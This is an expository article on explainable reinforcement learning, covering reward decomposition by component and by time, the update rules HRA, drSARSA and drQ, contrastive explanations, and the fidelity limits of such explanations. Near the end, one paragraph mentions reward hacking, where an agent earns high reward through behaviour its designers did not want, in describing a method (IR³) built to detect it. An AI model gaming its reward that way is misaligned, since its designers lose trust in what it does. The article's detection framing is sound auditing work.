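# Reward decomposition and temporal explanations for reinforcement learning agents in high-stakes decisions

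## What a single value estimate hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring it the most reward. Such agents play Go and many Atari games better than people do, and engineers have used the method in robotics and telecommunications. However, a trained agent does not give reasons for its actions. In a common design, it estimates the total future reward for each available action as a single number and takes the action with the highest number.

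Two groups of methods break down the value estimate. Reward decomposition splits it by kind of reward, so that an engineer can see how much of an action's estimated value comes from saving fuel and how much from avoiding a crash. Temporal explanations split it by time, or show the future that the agent is heading for. Both belong to explainable reinforcement learning, a field in which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Part of the demand for such methods comes from safety-critical or highly regulated fields, where *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) identifies opacity as an obstacle to using these agents.

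### One choice, worked by hand

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drone on a grid. The drone can go down, past four coins worth one point each, or up, to a treasure chest worth four points. Its state at any moment is the square it occupies and the prizes still on the grid. Its actions are the moves it can make, and its rewards are the points. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go down at the start, then keep following the coins".

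Points that come later count for less. The designer sets a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay, and in the drone's case it is 0.95. The Q-value of an action is then the total discounted future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In symbols, for a state *s*, an action *a* and a discount factor γ:

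Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the move itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the expectation, the average over all possible outcomes.

Chance plays no part on the drone's grid, so the sums are short. The first move earns nothing on either path.

- Going down: 0 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52
- Going up: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26

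A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the drone goes down. (An agent in a realistic task has no map from which to compute such sums. It learns estimates of them from experience, usually with a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a value for each action.)

One route brings small prizes along the way and the other a single large prize at the end, but someone who sees only 3.52 and 3.26 would probably think the two were nearly interchangeable. Both routes are worth exactly four points before discounting, so the drone's preference comes entirely from the discount factor. At a factor of 1 the routes would tie, and at any factor between 0 and 1 the drone would prefer the coins.

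If the chest held slightly more, 4.5 points, a drone with a discount factor of 0.95 would go up (3.67 against 3.52), while a drone with a factor of 0.90 would still go down (3.10 against 2.95), even though the grid is the same. A designer who lowered the factor to make training easier would therefore change the route, and the Q-values alone would not show why.

### The same sum, cut two ways

The table below lays out every contribution to the drone's two Q-values. Small mismatches in the last digit come from rounding.

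| Action and kind of reward | First move | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Down, chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up, coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up, chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Reward decomposition keeps the right-hand column. Each named part of the reward, here coins and chest, is a reward component, and the part of a Q-value that comes from it is a component value. For the drone, going down is worth 3.52 in coins and nothing from the chest, and the reverse is true of going up. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give an example with more at stake, in which a car in a racing game swerves. The total value of swerving doesn't show whether the car was heading for the goal or avoiding an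 obstacle, but separate values for progress and for the crash penalty would.

A split by time adds up the rows for each action and keeps the columns. Going down becomes the list 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, and going up becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. The lists show the reason for the drone's choice, which is that the coins give reward from the second time step onward, while the chest gives none until the fifth.

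Splitting the value only by component or only by time step still hides information. A chest component of 3.26 could come from a larger chest further away or from one worth about 3.43 points a single step away. Similarly, a value of 0.95 one step ahead could be one coin, or a two-point prize less a one-point penalty for scraping a wall. The difference would matter a good deal for a drone carrying something fragile, but a list of net rewards per step conceals it. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore write the Q-value as a sum over both components and time steps, which keeps the contribution of each component at each step. This gives a person more to read, since four components over forty steps make 160 numbers for each action.

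### Why the parts add up

On the drone's grid, the splits are exact because they only regroup the terms of a sum. They stay exact when chance is involved because of the linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

Suppose that one time in ten a gust grounds the drone before it has collected any coins. The Q-value of going down falls by a tenth, from 3.52 to 3.17. The expected contribution of each coin also falls by a tenth, to 0.86, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.73, and these still add up to 3.17. The rule is so useful because it does not require the rewards to be independent. Here they are completely dependent, since the drone gets either all four coins or none.

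To prove the split by time, Towers and colleagues separate the expected first reward from the expectation of everything after it, then do the same for the second reward, and so on. The split by kind also assumes that the overall reward is a sum, or at least a weighted sum, of its components. Many sensible objectives don't satisfy this assumption. Suppose a mission's reward is the lower of its speed and safety scores. If half of all flights score 4 for speed and 0 for safety, and the other half score the reverse, each score averages 2 but the reward is always 0. The average reward therefore can't be calculated from the average scores alone.

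All the components must also be values *of the same policy*, a condition that is easy to overlook. The coin component of going up must be the coins the drone will collect if it goes up and then follows its actual policy, not the coins it could collect if coins were its only goal. A learning method that gets this wrong can still produce sensibly named components that add up neatly, but they won't describe the agent's actual behavior.

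### Why the total does not give back the parts

Infinitely many lists of numbers sum to 3.52, and the sum doesn't show which list produced it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the Q-value a "bottleneck on the information exposed" and prove the point with a very small environment. An agent first moves to an upper or a lower position. In each position, one action gives a reward of 2 and another gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. The best attainable total is 2 by either route, so knowing that the start is worth 2 doesn't reveal which route the agent will take or what it will encounter on the way.

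Yau and colleagues conclude from this that the information for such an explanation has to be collected during training. That seems right for explaining the agent's own estimate, but it would be too strong as a claim about explaining trained agents in general, because an engineer who has the policy, and not just its Q-values, can gather new experience. Ruggeri and colleagues do so, treating the policy as a black box and training separate predictors of what follows from each action.

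But these are answers to different questions. Suppose the drone learned its values on the original grid and somebody has since emptied the chest. The drone still estimates 3.26 for going up, all of it from the chest, while a predictor trained on the present grid would give 0. An investigator needs the first figure to explain the drone's choice, but an operator who wants to know what will happen next needs the second. Yau and colleagues list several ordinary causes of such gaps, including differences between the training and test environments and systematic biases in the learning method.

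This quality is usually called fidelity. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. For an agent that acts over time, the definition has to be a little wider, covering how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes or does. In the example of the emptied chest, no single set of numbers could match both what the agent computes and what it does.

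### One decision or the whole policy

The drone's table covers one decision, made on one square. Researchers call this a local explanation. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example as a set of rules or a selection of revealing moments from many runs. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) class reward decomposition as local. They point out that a local explanation gives detail about a single decision but no information about the agent's behaviour in other contexts. An inspector could fully understand the arithmetic behind the drone's first move and still not know how it flies near people. Saulières adds a third kind of explanation, between local and global, which covers a particular sequence of interactions, such as the run that ended in an accident.

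Saliency maps, another kind of local explanation, are the standard alternative to reward decomposition. A saliency map is an image that highlights the parts of the agent's current input, such as regions of a game screen, that most influence its output. It does not show what the agent expects to gain from its decision.

Component values are part of the agent's own calculation if the designer trains the agent with them, whereas engineers usually make saliency maps after training. For this reason, Septon and colleagues warn that the maps may not be faithful to the underlying model. Milani and colleagues report that the conclusions people draw from the maps are highly subjective.

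People often ask an agent why it chose one action and not another. A contrastive explanation answers by comparing the chosen action, called the fact, with a named alternative, called the foil. For the drone, going down gains 3.52 in coins and gives up 3.26 in treasure. Broken down by time, it gains 2.71 over the three steps after the first move and gives up 2.44 at the last step. Either way, the margin is only about a quarter of a point. The comparison requires good value estimates for actions that the agent would not normally take and has less reason to practise. By the definition of a Q-value, the foil is a single departure from the policy, after which the agent returns to its usual rule, so it does not represent the best plan that a human critic might have had in mind.

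### What exactness leaves open

People who are accountable for a decision, such as an engineer signing off a controller or a clinician reviewing a recommended dose, will want to know whether they can rely on this kind of explanation. The fact that the parts add up is only a fairly weak reason to take it seriously, because a mathematically exact split can still be learned wrongly, be misread, or omit what matters.

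Learning the wrong component values is a practical danger. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that one earlier algorithm learned component values that did not reflect its own policy, so explanations built on them could mislead. Misreading an explanation is harder to detect, because people see no reason to check one that looks reasonable. Milani and colleagues caution that plausible but invalid explanations may increase trust in an agent without reflecting how it decides.

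The drone example shows that expected values leave out some risks even when they are split by kind and by time. In one flight out of ten, a gust makes the drone lose all four coins. If the gust were replaced by four independent mishaps, each with a one-in-ten chance of losing a different coin, every expected value in the table would stay the same. But the chance of the drone returning with no coins would drop from one in ten to one in ten thousand.

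## Splitting the value by kind of reward

Researchers first split rewards by kind to make agents easier to build and quicker to train, and later used the parts as explanations. The early learning rules therefore did not always estimate the component values under the agent's own policy, which explanations require.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learned Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. The combined policy is optimal if the subagents use Sarsa, which learns from the actions the whole agent actually takes, but suboptimal if they use ordinary Q-learning, where each subagent learns as though it alone would choose every later action.

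The hybrid reward architecture, or HRA, puts the subagents into one neural network with a separate output, or head, for each reward component. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to speed up learning. In one of the paper's tests, an agent collects five fruits placed at random among ten spots on a 10 × 10 grid. The total value depends on where the agent is and which fruits remain, so there are roughly 64,000 combinations to learn. The value of a single fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there, so there are 200. HRA clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network built on the same network in this task, and it scored above human level in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

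The use of reward decomposition for explanation came from work on programming. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues studied programs in which the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning. They let the programmer tag each reward with a type, such as "lightning strike" or the location of a particular fruit. This takes little extra work, since anyone who writes a reward function has already thought about the separate circumstances that produce reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning agents in general. They point to an agent for the strategy game Dota 2 whose reward was already a sum of more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth.

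In symbols, let C be the set of reward components and R_c the reward function of component c. Then, for a policy π:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q_c^π(s, a) = E[ r_c,0 + γ r_c,1 + γ² r_c,2 + … ]

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

Here r_c,0, r_c,1, … are the rewards of type c at successive steps. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the weighted version, in which the designer multiplies each component by a number w_c and the Q-value becomes Σ_c w_c Q_c^π(s, a). Any explanation has to include the weights, because an expected 0.02 crashes looks negligible next to a minute of delay but takes 10 points off the total when the weight is −500. The formula also holds π fixed, so if a designer doubles the weight on crashes, the new sum gives the value of the *old* policy under the new weights, and a retrained agent might well drive differently.

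### Three rules for learning the parts

An agent that learns component values updates them after every move. Suppose it took action *a* in state *s*, received the rewards r_c and arrived in state *s′*. For each component it then adjusts its estimate:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence in square brackets. That evidence includes the value of some next action *a′*, and Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three ways of choosing it:

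- HRA uses the action with the highest Q_c(s′, a′), which is the best next action for component c alone.
- Decomposed reward SARSA (drSARSA) uses the next action of the exploring policy, which usually takes the best-looking action but sometimes takes a random one to gather experience.
- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the highest sum Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′), which is the best next action overall.

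A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a car can either keep its speed in the next state, worth 8 for progress and −6 for crashes, or slow down, worth 5 for progress and −1 for crashes. Slowing down is better overall, by 4 to 2. Suppose also that the exploring policy picks an action at random one time in five, so that it slows down 90% of the time. The three rules then feed these next-state values into the update:

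| Rule | Next action used | Progress | Crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Keep speed for progress, slow down for crashes | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| drSARSA, on average | Slow down 90%, keep speed 10% | 5.3 | −1.5 | 3.8 |
| drQ | Slow down | 5 | −1 | 4 |

No way of driving could earn the 7 points in HRA's row, because HRA takes the maximum for each component and then adds, when it should add first. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the overestimation to this order and notes that it arises when the components disagree about the best action. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that acting on HRA's sum does not generally give an optimal policy, but accepted this to get values that a network could learn easily.

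They also tried a variant in which every component evaluates a policy that picks moves uniformly at random, and it did better in the fruit task. In the car example, it would give 6.5 for progress and −3.5 for crashes. These values are consistent and add up to the correct total for a car that drives at random. However, the agent uses them to pick the action that looks best instead of driving at random, so they don't predict the rewards it will receive.

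The fault in drSARSA is milder. Its component values are correct for the exploring policy, but engineers normally switch exploration off after training. For example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff and loses 10 points if it falls. If it takes a random one of four actions 10% of the time, it steps off the edge on about 2.5% of moves, so each step along the edge carries an expected penalty of about 0.25 points. The deployed agent never steps off, yet its explanation would still include the danger of falling. Reducing exploration does not solve the problem, because the agent has to try actions it would not otherwise choose to estimate their values well.

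Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a rule that Kok and Vlassis proposed in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* contains the same idea under the name "empathic" planning. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's update with a drQ-style update and describes the differences as slight. The updates differ only in the next action they use, but this matters to someone who reads the component values as reasons, because the next action determines whose behavior those values describe.

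### The cell below the treasure

HRA's fault shows up in a single decision in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasure chests. Gold is worth 10 points and the better chest 15. Reaching a chest, a cliff or the monster ends the episode. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent there and found it stuck in the cell directly below the treasure. The correct move is up, but the agent goes right, hits the wall, and stays in place until the episode runs out.

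The component values show why the agent prefers the wall, whereas the total Q-values show only that it does. HRA's estimates for the treasure are similar to those of the other rules, but its estimates for gold include extra reward for each of the three moves that do not end the episode. HRA learned the gold component as if the agent would head for the gold after bumping into the wall, and the treasure component as if the agent would step up to the chest, but the agent cannot do both as its next move.

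With this experiment's discount factor of 0.99, even a small phantom reward can do harm. Going up is worth 15. Bumping into the wall and then going up is worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, which is only 0.15 less. Under HRA's rule, any gold the agent could reach within about 400 steps adds more than 0.15 to the value of bumping into the wall. After the bump, the agent is in the same cell with the same estimates, so it bumps into the wall again.

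*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* calls such traps attractors and works out when they occur. In its two-reward example, the agent waits forever if the discount factor exceeds each reward's share of their total. For rewards of 15 and 10, the larger share is 0.6, and most designers set the discount factor far above that.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ avoids this fault. If the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of state, action and component, each entry converges with probability 1 to the true value of that component under the optimal policy. As in ordinary Q-learning, this requires that the agent update every state-action pair infinitely often, and that its learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

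The total converges because all the components use the same next action, so their updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update, which was already known to converge. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. Standard proofs rely on a contraction, a mapping that brings any two sets of estimates closer together each time the learner applies it. Early in training, drQ does not appear to have one, because a component's target can jump whenever another action becomes the best overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that a contraction does exist after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing, and drQ then only has to estimate the value components of a fixed policy.

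When two actions have exactly the same total value, the optimal policy's component values may not be uniquely defined until the designer fixes a rule for breaking ties. With a discount factor of 1, for example, the drone on the grid values four coins and a four-point chest equally. On a square one move before the fork, an optimal drone could therefore expect four points in coins or four in treasure.

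A car or a spacecraft has too many possible states to list in a table, so Juozapaitis and colleagues give a deep version, drDQN, which estimates the component values with neural networks. Like a standard deep Q-network, it stores past experience and trains on random samples of it. For each sample, an older copy of the networks picks the best next action overall, and every component trains towards its own reward plus its own discounted value for that action. The theorem does not extend to this version. drDQN came close to the true component values in CliffWorld, but this is an empirical result on a small grid.

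Good performance is weak evidence that the components are right, because the agent acts on their total. If the progress estimate is 3 points too high in some state and the crash estimate is 3 points too low, the errors cancel. The car then drives as it should, but its explanation overstates both the progress reward and the crash penalty it expects. Septon and colleagues used HRA to learn the components for their explanations even though Juozapaitis and colleagues had already shown its flaw. They checked in a highway driving simulation that HRA learned about as well as an agent without the split. The result is reassuring about the driving, but the check could not show whether the component values described the car's policy.

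### Comparing two actions

If the component values are accurate, a contrastive explanation takes only a subtraction. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation, or RDX, of action a₁ over action a₂ as the list of differences

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

with one entry for each component. A positive entry is an advantage of a₁ and a negative entry a disadvantage. The entries add up to the difference between the two Q-values, and a bar chart can show them all at once.

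With ten or more components, the chart becomes hard to take in. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, picks out the entries that settle the matter. It consists of a set of advantages, MSX⁺, and a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻, which follow from four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. Call the sum d.
2. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d.
3. Take the sum of MSX⁺ and subtract its smallest member. The result, v, is the just-insufficient advantage.
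4. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v.

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen, and any remaining ties are broken alphabetically. Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d always gives a smallest set, so finding MSX⁺ takes no search. If a₁ has no disadvantages, both sets are empty by convention.

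Suppose a car brakes, and a passenger asks why it did not drive on. The RDX is:

| Component | Braking minus driving on |
|---|---|
| Collision | +4 |
| Lane | +3 |
| Fuel | +1 |
| Time | −5 |
| Comfort | −1 |

Braking is preferred because its advantages add up to 8 and its disadvantages to d = 6. Avoiding a collision contributes only 4, which is less than d, but together with lane-keeping it contributes 7, so MSX⁺ is collision and lane. Without lane-keeping, the smaller of the two, MSX⁺ would total v = 7 − 3 = 4. The lost time, at 5, already exceeds v, so MSX⁻ is time alone, and the explanation leaves out fuel and comfort. In words, the car brakes because avoiding a collision and keeping its lane together outweigh all the disadvantages of braking, and both reasons are needed because the lost time alone would outweigh either one.

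Erwig and colleagues' original definition had only the positive half. In their fruit game, the agent prefers going right to going up because three fruits together give it an advantage of 0.22, against disadvantages of 0.20. For going right over going left, one fruit's advantage of 0.14 is enough to outweigh disadvantages of about 0.12. When they computed the explanations for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, the vast majority needed just one of the nine reward types. Such short explanations suit readers with little time, but a game with eight interchangeable fruits and one hazard may be unusually easy for the method. An older definition for planning problems, by Khan, Poupart and Black, required proof that the chosen action beats *every* alternative. These explanations tend to be longer, since an action can beat different alternatives for different reasons.

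Compression also hides how close the decision was. The passenger who hears "collision and lane, despite the time" does not learn that the margin was 2 points, or that an overestimate of 3 points in the collision component would have made the car choose the wrong action. Someone who has to approve the car's decisions would want the full RDX next to the short version.

### Who chooses the components

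The mathematics puts almost no limit on how a designer can divide up a reward. As van Seijen and colleagues note, infinitely many divisions of the same reward are possible. For the braking car, a few harmless-looking changes are enough to produce different reasons for the same decision:

| Components | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | Collision, lane | Time |
| Collision and lane merged into "safety" (+7) | Safety | Time |
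| Fuel and time merged into "travel cost" (−4) | Collision, lane | Travel cost, comfort |
| Collision split into pedestrians (+2) and vehicles (+2) | Lane, pedestrians, vehicles | Time, comfort |

The policy, the total reward and the margin of 2 points are the same in every row. In the table-based version of drQ, the agent would also learn the totals in the same way, because the sum of the updates does not depend on how the reward is divided. (Under HRA, a different division can also change the agent's behavior.) But an engineer who saw the third row might start worrying about passenger comfort, which the first row leaves out. And a company that wanted safety to appear as the main reason for its car's choice could merge components until it did. For high-stakes uses, it therefore seems wise to write down the components and the reasons for choosing them before anyone looks at an explanation.

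Some divisions have no meaning for users. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that works with logarithms of values. Because logarithms exist only for positive numbers, the algorithm keeps positive and negative rewards in separate channels. This reward decomposition works well for the algorithm, but a user would learn from it only that the gains outweigh the losses.

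Objectives that are not sums, such as the mission whose reward is the lower of its speed and safety scores, cause a different problem. A designer can still write that reward as a sum, because the lower of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the distance between them. For the earlier mix of flights, which always score 4 on one measure and 0 on the other, the expected components are 1 for speed, 1 for safety and −2 for "imbalance", which correctly add up to 0. But the imbalance component, which decides the result, exists only to make the algebra work, and telling a pilot that a route was rejected for imbalance would not help much.

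A language model can also propose the components. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the Python code of a reward function and told it to identify the meaningful parts and rewrite the code to return each one separately. A second instance of the model checks the new code, and a third diagnoses errors. The system then runs the trained policy in a simulator to estimate what each component will bring and when. Kim and colleagues tested the system on controlling four connected water tanks. They report that it matched 96.7% of users' questions to the right explanation tool, but that figure does not measure whether it proposed the right components. The simulation results also describe what the policy earns in the simulator, not the estimates on which the agent acted.

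### Learning the components instead

Several groups have tried to have an algorithm choose the components instead of a person, which requires a criterion for a good division. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019), by Grimm and Singh, proposes two: an agent should be able to obtain each component without obtaining the others, and no component should be trivial. Under these criteria, components resemble separate resources that an agent can collect. This fits coins and treasure well but fits the car badly, because a driver who stays in lane also avoids many collisions, and people may have good reasons to want the two listed separately. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a related approach, but could compute the components only for situations that its own policy had produced.

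*RD2*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020), presented a criterion that depends on the state instead of the policy. Its example is a grid with a monster that takes away 2 points and a treasure that adds 2. The sum rule would allow splitting the reward into two equal halves, splitting it into the whole reward and zero, or adding an arbitrary quantity to one part and subtracting it from the other. *RD2* excludes such splits by requiring each component to depend on as little information about the state as possible, and on some information that the other components do not use. The monster component then needs only the positions of the agent and the monster.

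Their network was given only the total reward, but it separated the two sources almost perfectly. When the agent reaches the treasure and collides with the monster in the same step, its total reward is 0, the same as when nothing happens. The network still recovered 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. In the Atari game UpNDown, it separated the reward for hitting a flag from the reward for jumping on another car.

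The NeurIPS reviewers were mostly favourable but raised some doubts. One called the approach "dynamics-blind" because it considers which parts of the state predict the immediate reward and ignores how the environment changes over time. The same reviewer found the choice of Atari games unusual, but the reply to the reviews settled that concern. Another asked what would happen with more channels than sources of reward. This matters for explanation because someone still has to guess the number of components in advance.

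*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. A component value shows what kind of reward the agent expects but not which parts of the state the expectation depends on, so the method learns a mask for each component that lets through some features of the state and blocks the rest. Training favors masks that keep enough information to predict the component (sufficiency), keep little else (sparsity) and overlap little with one another (orthogonality). One variant, R-Mask, learns both the masks and the components from the total reward.

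In the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, R-Mask's masks picked out the farmer and the gopher. A version without these constraints highlighted a passing bird. Lu and colleagues also measured how often the agent's best action stayed the same when it saw only the masked state. It did so about 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so about a third of the decisions there depended on information the masks had removed. Agreement in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88% without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements, which means that these requirements made the explanations tidier but less faithful in the harder game. Lu and colleagues name interdependent rewards as a difficulty, and Ms. Pac-Man has them, since eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible.

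Components learned this way have no labels. In Gopher, Lu and colleagues had to inspect the results by hand to work out which of the two channels was the gopher reward. This is easy when the rules of the game are known, but in a hospital or a power grid, the person labelling the components would be making a judgement that the learning method cannot check.

Most of the newer methods divide something other than the Q-value's reward components. drQ is still the reference method for reward decomposition in the original sense, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for radio networks, presents it as its main example. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) instead fits a simple formula to the agent's value function, either a weighted sum of state features or one that also includes their interactions. In a simulated taxi task, the weights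 identified having the passenger on board as an important subgoal. That result is sensible, but it describes a feature of the state, not a kind of reward.

*IR³* (2026) decomposes the reward function itself to detect reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behavior that its designers did not want. The method first reconstructs a reward function whose last step is a weighted sum of a network's internal signals. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then rewrites those signals as a combination of a few learned features at a time, so that each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. An auditor could use these contributions to find out that a reward function favors something it should not. However, they only explain the reward for past behavior and don't include an estimate of what an agent expects from its next action.

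## Splitting the value by time

Component values don't show when rewards are expected, so a car's estimate of −5 for lost time could mean one long wait at the next junction or a short delay at every junction. Two methods recover the timing. Temporal reward decomposition (TRD), from Towers and colleagues, trains the agent's own network to predict the reward at each of the next N steps. Temporal policy decomposition (TPD), from Ruggeri and colleagues, leaves the agent unchanged and trains separate predictors of what will happen at each future step under its policy.

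### A network that outputs a list

A standard deep Q-network has one output for each action, the estimated Q-value. Under TRD it has N + 1:

E[r₀], γE[r₁], …, γ^(N−1) E[r_(N−1)], remainder

The first N entries are the discounted rewards the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and the remainder is the total discounted reward it expects after that. The agent adds up each action's list to get its Q-value and takes the action with the highest total, as before. With six actions and N = 40, the network needs 246 outputs instead of six.

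Towers and colleagues train such a network by giving each entry in the list its own target. They do this because the entries did not converge to the expected rewards when they tried the simplest method, which is to add up the list and correct the total with the ordinary Q-learning rule. That is not surprising, since different lists can have the same total.

The targets come from the next state. Suppose the agent has moved, received a reward and arrived somewhere new, where the network already has a list for each action. The training rule picks the list with the highest total. A reward three steps away from the new state is four steps away from the old one, so every entry moves along one place and shrinks by the discount factor. The reward that the agent has just received fills the gap at the front. At the back, the last single step no longer fits, so its value joins the remainder. For the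 drone on the grid, with N = 3 and a first move down, the calculation looks like this:

| | First move | 1 step later | 2 steps later | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List for the next square | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The same list times 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Target for the starting square | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.67 |

Training nudges the starting square's list towards the bottom row. The entries in that row add up to 3.52, the target that ordinary Q-learning would use for the total. All of them are based on the same next action, the one that is best overall, so every entry is a prediction about the same policy, as with the drQ rule for reward components.

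For tasks that last hundreds or thousands of steps, one output per step is impractical, so Towers and colleagues let each entry cover w consecutive steps. N entries then reach N × w steps ahead. With N = 2 and w = 2, the drone's list is 0.95, 1.76, 0.81 for going down and 0, 0, 3.26 for going up. Training then uses stored sequences of w moves. Their discounted rewards fill the first entry, and the list for the state at the end of the sequence fills the others. Because the agent made those moves when it recorded the experience, they can include random or outdated choices. Wider groups let more of this past behavior into a list that should describe the present policy.

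Towers and colleagues trained their Atari agents with QDagger, which passes on the skill of an existing agent (the teacher) to a new one (the student), rather than training them from scratch. The student first learns from a store of the teacher's past moves and then plays for itself, with an added penalty for choosing differently from the teacher. The students came close to their teachers' scores, but they were still new networks. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) suggests that a student could either replace its teacher or explain it. If the student replaces the teacher, the agent uses the numbers in the explanation to choose its actions. If it only explains the teacher, the explanation relies on a second network's estimates, and nobody can check the individual entries against the teacher, which has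 only totals.

A similar gap exists in agents that use a value estimate only as a critic during training, while another part of the agent chooses the actions. TRD has a version for these agents, but its list breaks down the critic's estimate, not the choice of action.

### Separate predictors for any outcome

TPD can predict more than rewards. The user defines an outcome function, which assigns a number to every transition, meaning a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. The expected future outcome (EFO) is the average of that number h steps ahead, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy:

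O_h(s, a) = E[o_h]

If the outcome is the reward, the EFO is the undiscounted expected reward at step h. If the outcome is 1 when a certain event happens and 0 otherwise, the EFO is the probability of that event at step h. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people find such probabilities particularly easy to interpret. This seems plausible, since a person can understand "a 30% chance of running out of fuel in six steps" without knowing the reward function, but their experiments were simulations and did not test it.

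TRD's estimates can be interpreted as probabilities only when each step's reward is either 0 or 1, because the expected reward then equals the probability of getting it. Towers and colleagues interpret their Atari lists this way because training clips the rewards to between −1 and 1. This interpretation fails in tasks with both gains and losses, because the two can cancel out in the expected value.

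Ruggeri and colleagues do not learn EFOs directly. They first learn fixed-horizon values, each of which adds up the outcomes of the first h steps:

F_h(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + … + γ^(h−1) O_(h−1)(s, a)

The learning rule comes from De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to keep learning stable rather than to explain anything. After a move from *s* to *s′* with outcome *o*, it adjusts the value for every horizon:

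F_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) F_h(s, a) + α [o + γF_(h−1)(s′, a′)]

F₀ is always 0 because it covers no steps. F₁ therefore learns from observed outcomes alone, F₂ learns from observed outcomes and F₁, and so on up to the longest horizon. An ordinary Q-value, by contrast, learns from its own estimate one step later. If a neural network stores the values and the data come from a different policy, errors can feed back until the estimates diverge. Fixed-horizon values avoid this loop, although De Asis and colleagues note that their argument for neural networks assumes that the horizons do not share weights. For a large problem, a single network for all horizons would probably need the fewest computing resources, but its horizons would share weights.

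The same rule makes it possible to learn about actions that the policy would never take. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the drone would find four steps after going up. To learn this by watching, she would need flights that start with a move up and then follow the policy for four steps, but a drone that always goes down never makes such a flight. The update needs only a single recorded move up and the square where it ended. The next action, *a′*, comes from the policy, not the record, so the data can come from a drone that explores at random.

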